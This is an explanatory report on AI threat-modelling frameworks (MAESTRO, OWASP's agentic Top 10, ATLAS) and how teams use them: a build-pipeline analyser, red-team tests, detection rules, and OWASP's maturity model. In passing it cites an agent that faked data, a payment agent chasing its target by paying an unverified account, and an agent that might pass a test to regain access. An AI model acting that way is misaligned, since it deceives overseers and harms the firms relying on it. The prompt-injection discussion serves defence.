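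*Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares three threat modelling methods designed for AI, though not MAESTRO. The researchers worked with a small German company whose software reads customers' emails and writes market reports. They applied all three methods, then used OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications to see what the methods had missed. All three found data poisoning, and two found prompt injection. None found excessive agency, misinformation or supply chain vulnerabilities, even though one of them draws on ATLAS.

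Seven of the company's developers reviewed the results. One called prompt injection "a real eye-opener" and said the team would not have noticed the risk of data leaking through cloud services. But the developers rated the methods from a written report, without having used them. They said they would need templates, brief training and a link to their work-tracking system to adopt one.

### MAESTRO in a build pipeline

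A threat model goes out of date when developers give an agent a new tool. In February 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance published an account by Steven Leath and Ken Huang of TITO, a free program that repeats the analysis whenever the code changes. It runs in the build pipeline, the automatic checks a change must pass before it is added to the product. TITO searches the code for calls to language models, tools and memory, assigns them to MAESTRO's layers, and traces how data moves between them.

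Leath and Huang demonstrated TITO on an agent that could run commands, handle files, browse the web, query a database and send notifications. In about three seconds, TITO found 24 assets, such as databases and passwords, and 169 data flows between them. It also reported nine threats, the worst of which was an exposed access key that an ordinary scanner would also have caught.

TITO's more useful finding was that nothing checked the model's output before a tool acted on it, so a successful prompt injection could have given an attacker control of the server. Four lesser findings each described data that passed unchecked from one component to another. A team might have ignored any one of them, but together they showed that there were no checks between the user and the database.

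A team can set TITO to block any change that introduces a severe threat, and to report only the threats that the change adds. Leath and Huang say that every agent with tools has critical findings, so developers would see the same warnings every time if TITO reported every threat. For the same reason, a critical finding does little to show which of a company's agents is the most dangerous.

According to Leath and Huang, developers who see these reports start adding validation and permission checks. This is the clearest claim in any of these accounts that a framework led teams to change their software. But it comes from TITO's maker and MAESTRO's author, who name no team and give no figures for the changes or false alarms. TITO covers only Layers 1 to 3, because the other layers are harder to see in code.

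The building firm could use TITO to find out that its payment agent's decisions reach the bank without any check. TITO could not detect that the agent had learned to chase its target, because that tendency is in the model rather than in the firm's code.

### Red-team tests and detection rules

Red teams can use the same lists to decide which attacks to try. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong, 2026) combined an adapted version of STRIDE with OWASP's list for language model applications and used the result to assess a chatbot. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 80% to 15%, though the test covered only one chatbot in a sandbox. Teams can practise attacking agents on FinBot, an application OWASP offers for this purpose.

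ATLAS is the natural starting point for detection rules because its techniques describe what attackers do. *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on rating AI risks, mentions a playbook that turns ATLAS into attack mappings and mitigations for the staff who defend a company's systems.

Knowing a technique's name isn't enough to detect it. NHIMG, which publishes guidance on the identities that software uses, warns that teams claim to cover ATLAS techniques without knowing which logs would reveal them. It recommends that teams ask, for each technique, what evidence would prove that it happened, where that evidence would be, and who would respond.

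For AI Agent Tool Invocation, the building firm might answer "a payment to an unverified account", "the bank's records" and "the finance manager". A rule written from those answers would also catch the payment that the agent made to improve its figures. A catalogue of attacks can therefore give a team some protection against misalignment, if the team describes the evidence by what the agent did rather than what an attacker wanted.

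### A rogue agent in a small project

Velida worked through OWASP's advice on ASI10, Rogue Agents, for the health assistant Biotrackr and listed four ways it could go rogue. An update could change the model's behaviour, the agent framework could have a bug, the model's provider could start returning manipulated responses, or somebody could accidentally alter the assistant's instructions. Three of these need no attacker, but they are mostly reliability problems. A changed model might have picked up a bad objective, but Velida's examples are about choosing the wrong tools and misreading health data.

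Velida illustrates the response with a hypothetical incident in which the assistant, after a model update, calls all 12 of its tools for every message, even a greeting. Velida would cut off the assistant's access, rewrite its instructions, fix the model version, test the result, restore access and finally delete any conversations that contained misleading health advice. This plan suits a malfunction that shows up in every conversation. It would work less well against an agent that misbehaved only under pressure, because the agent might pass the test and regain access.

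Velida's account matches Biotrackr's existing features to OWASP's advice and then explains what is missing, such as an alert for when more than half of requests fail within a minute. It therefore does not show how much of the design came from ASI10. ASI10 gave Velida a useful list of further work, but the account reports no rogue behaviour.

### Products and audits

OWASP's work also helps companies choose products. In March, OWASP (2026) promoted materials that include criteria for assessing AI red-teaming vendors. It also publishes a map of products for securing agents.

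Vendors use the lists to market their products. Zenity's blog post *2025 Gartner SRM Summit* advertises an article on how the company's product implements OWASP's 2026 list for language model applications. A shared list makes such claims easier to compare, since a buyer can ask every vendor what its product does about each entry, but the buyer also needs to know how each vendor interprets the entry. A product sold as protection against ASI10 might look only for compromised agents, because readers disagree about whether the entry covers any others.

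Evidence is thinnest for audits, and accounts of a real audit in which one of these frameworks made a difference are hard to find. In *The State of Security by Design and Threat Modeling in 2025* (2025), a survey of security practitioners by the vendor Security Compass, regulatory compliance was one of the main reasons for investing in threat modelling. *AAGATE* (2025), a platform design also led by Huang, uses MAESTRO for the part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework in which an organisation identifies its risks. A company could show an auditor the resulting list.

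### Adoption claims and surveys

When Sotiropoulos and colleagues introduced the Top 10 for agents, they listed companies that had taken up OWASP's earlier work on agents. These companies used it in very different ways.

| Company | What it did, by OWASP's account | What that shows |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Referred to the threat list in its own taxonomy of agent failures | A citation |
| NVIDIA | Referred heavily to the threat modelling guide in its safety and security framework | A citation, apparently a substantial one |
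| GoDaddy | Put OWASP's proposed naming service for agents into production | A working system, but one that helps agents find and identify each other |
| Amazon Web Services | Has products that "reference or embed" the threats and mitigations, as does Microsoft | Unclear, because OWASP doesn't name the products or describe any change to them |

Of these examples, only GoDaddy's is definitely a change to a running system, and it didn't involve a threat taxonomy. Microsoft and Amazon are also not fully independent sources, since Sotiropoulos lists staff from both on the board that reviewed the Top 10. One of them, Peter Bryan, helped write Microsoft's taxonomy.

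Academic papers can present a mapping to an existing framework as if it were a test. Arora and Hastings (2025), in *Securing Agentic AI Systems*, propose a seven-layer security framework and validate it by matching the layers to 12 ATLAS tactics. They did not try the framework on a system, and their 12 tactics leave out AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, the two ATLAS tactics specific to AI. The match shows that the framework has a place for most kinds of attacker activity, but not that its defences would stop any of them.

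Thoughtworks was more cautious about ATLAS. In April 2026 it placed the catalogue under "Assess", its category for things worth exploring, which ranks below "Trial" and "Adopt".

No survey from 2025 or 2026 with a published sample and question seems to ask security teams which of the three frameworks they use. The closest is the *State of Threat Modeling Report* from IriusRisk, a company that sells threat modelling software, and it covers threat modelling in general. Shostack + Friends, who promoted the 2024–2025 edition, say that more than 60 organisations contributed to it and that 88% of respondents use STRIDE. According to the report, most companies combine STRIDE with parts of at least three other methods. MAESTRO could be one of those methods, but the published highlights don't show whether it is.

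Larger surveys have asked about AI and security more broadly. SANS Institute's *SEC536* (2026) describes a survey of 536 people that found companies' governance had not kept pace with their adoption of AI. *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026*, from the security vendor Darktrace, covers 1,540 people in 14 countries.

Gartner's *OWASP top 10 for LLMs* includes one poll that compares frameworks. Half the votes went to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, 20% to MAESTRO, and 10% each to ATLAS, an OWASP guide and a Google framework. Gartner doesn't give the question or the number of voters. Ten people could have produced these results, so they are not evidence that MAESTRO is twice as popular as ATLAS.

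### Criticisms and OWASP's maturity model

A common complaint is that there is too much overlapping guidance, and OWASP's co-lead, John Sotiropoulos, partly agrees. "There is a cognitive tax on us giving you stuff again and again," he told a conference in June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

Other critics want the frameworks to do more, and such demands tend to lead to more guidance. Chang and colleagues say that ATLAS is based on documented attacks rather than anticipated ones, and that it prescribes no controls, so organisations have to combine it with other frameworks. Their claim about controls is too strong, because ATLAS includes mitigations, although each company must decide who carries them out. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* argues that adopting frameworks is not enough without protection while the agent runs. This is reasonable, but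 HiddenLayer sells such protection.

Practitioners also disagree about checklists. Bishop Fox warns against getting "bogged down in conceptual models" and judges a threat model by whether it improves the system, while the German developers asked for checklists. The two views are compatible if a team does its own analysis first and then uses a checklist to find what it missed, as Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues did with OWASP's list. The Infosecurity Magazine opinion article *Turning the OWASP Agentic Top 10 into Operational AI Security* recommends comparing each proposed agent with the Top 10 early in its design.

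OWASP's main reply is the Enterprise Adoption Maturity Model, which it published in June 2026 as part of *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*. The model compares how much an organisation's agents can do with how well the organisation controls them. It has six levels of deployment:

| Level | What the organisation has |
|---|---|
| AT0 | AI tools that staff use without approval |
| AT1 | An assistant that a vendor fully controls |
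| AT2 | An AI platform that uses the organisation's data but can't run arbitrary code |
| AT3 | An agent that staff set up with little or no programming and that acts on real data |
| AT4 | An agent that writes and runs code |
| AT5 | An agent that the organisation built itself |

Governance has four levels. At Level 0, the organisation has no policies for agents, and at Level 1 it runs pilot projects without clear limits on what the agents may decide. Level 2 requires a person to approve high-impact decisions. At Level 3, the organisation monitors its agents continuously, can switch them off, and enforces its policies with software.

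A table marks each combination green, yellow or red. "Don't operate in the red cells," said Ariel Fogel, who introduced the model. An organisation in a red cell can improve its controls or reduce what the agent may do. If the building firm wrote its own payment agent, it would be at AT5. If its governance were weak, it could let the agent prepare payments and have a clerk send them. It would not need to read a list of threats first.

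The model is simpler than another list of threats, but it depends on organisations rating themselves honestly. In *The Agentic Maturity Model Is Missing an Axis*, Saleme compares two organisations that both claim Level 3. One relied on its own staff's assessment, while the other had outsiders attack its agents and publish the evidence. OWASP's table puts both in the same cell, so Saleme proposes recording the kind of evidence behind each claim. The difference matters little to a team that uses the model privately to decide what to fix first. It would matter more if customers or regulators began to accept the levels as proof, and OWASP has already offered recognition and certification to organisations that put its Top 10 into practice.

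### Whether any team has found misalignment this way

None of these accounts describes a team that found a misaligned agent by using OWASP's lists, MAESTRO or ATLAS. The closest example is Bishop Fox's hypothetical flight-booking agent, which might buy a ticket for the wrong year because later dates cost less. This resembles specification gaming, since the ticket is the cheapest. But Bishop Fox treats the error as a misreading of the request, and none of the threats it lists for the relevant MAESTRO layer describes that error. An experienced analyst thought of the failure while using MAESTRO and might have done so without it.

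Companies rarely publish their threat models, so some team may have found such a problem and kept it private. A more basic obstacle is that threat modelling before launch works from diagrams and TITO works from code, but a model's learned habits appear in neither. They show up when the agent runs. For example, Jason Lemkin discovered the Replit agent's fake data while using the product, Andrew learned about the cancelled gym reservation from the agent itself, and ordinary security monitoring exposed what the agents were doing at Britain's AI Security Institute.

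A team could look for misalignment more directly by adding a behavioural test to its threat model. The building firm could copy its payment system, replace the bank with a simulation, and give the agent a bill that it can't properly close because the supplier's account has failed its check. The firm could then see whether the agent asks for help or searches the archive. OWASP's advice to test agents for inconsistent behaviour is broad enough to include such a test, but the firm would have to design it.
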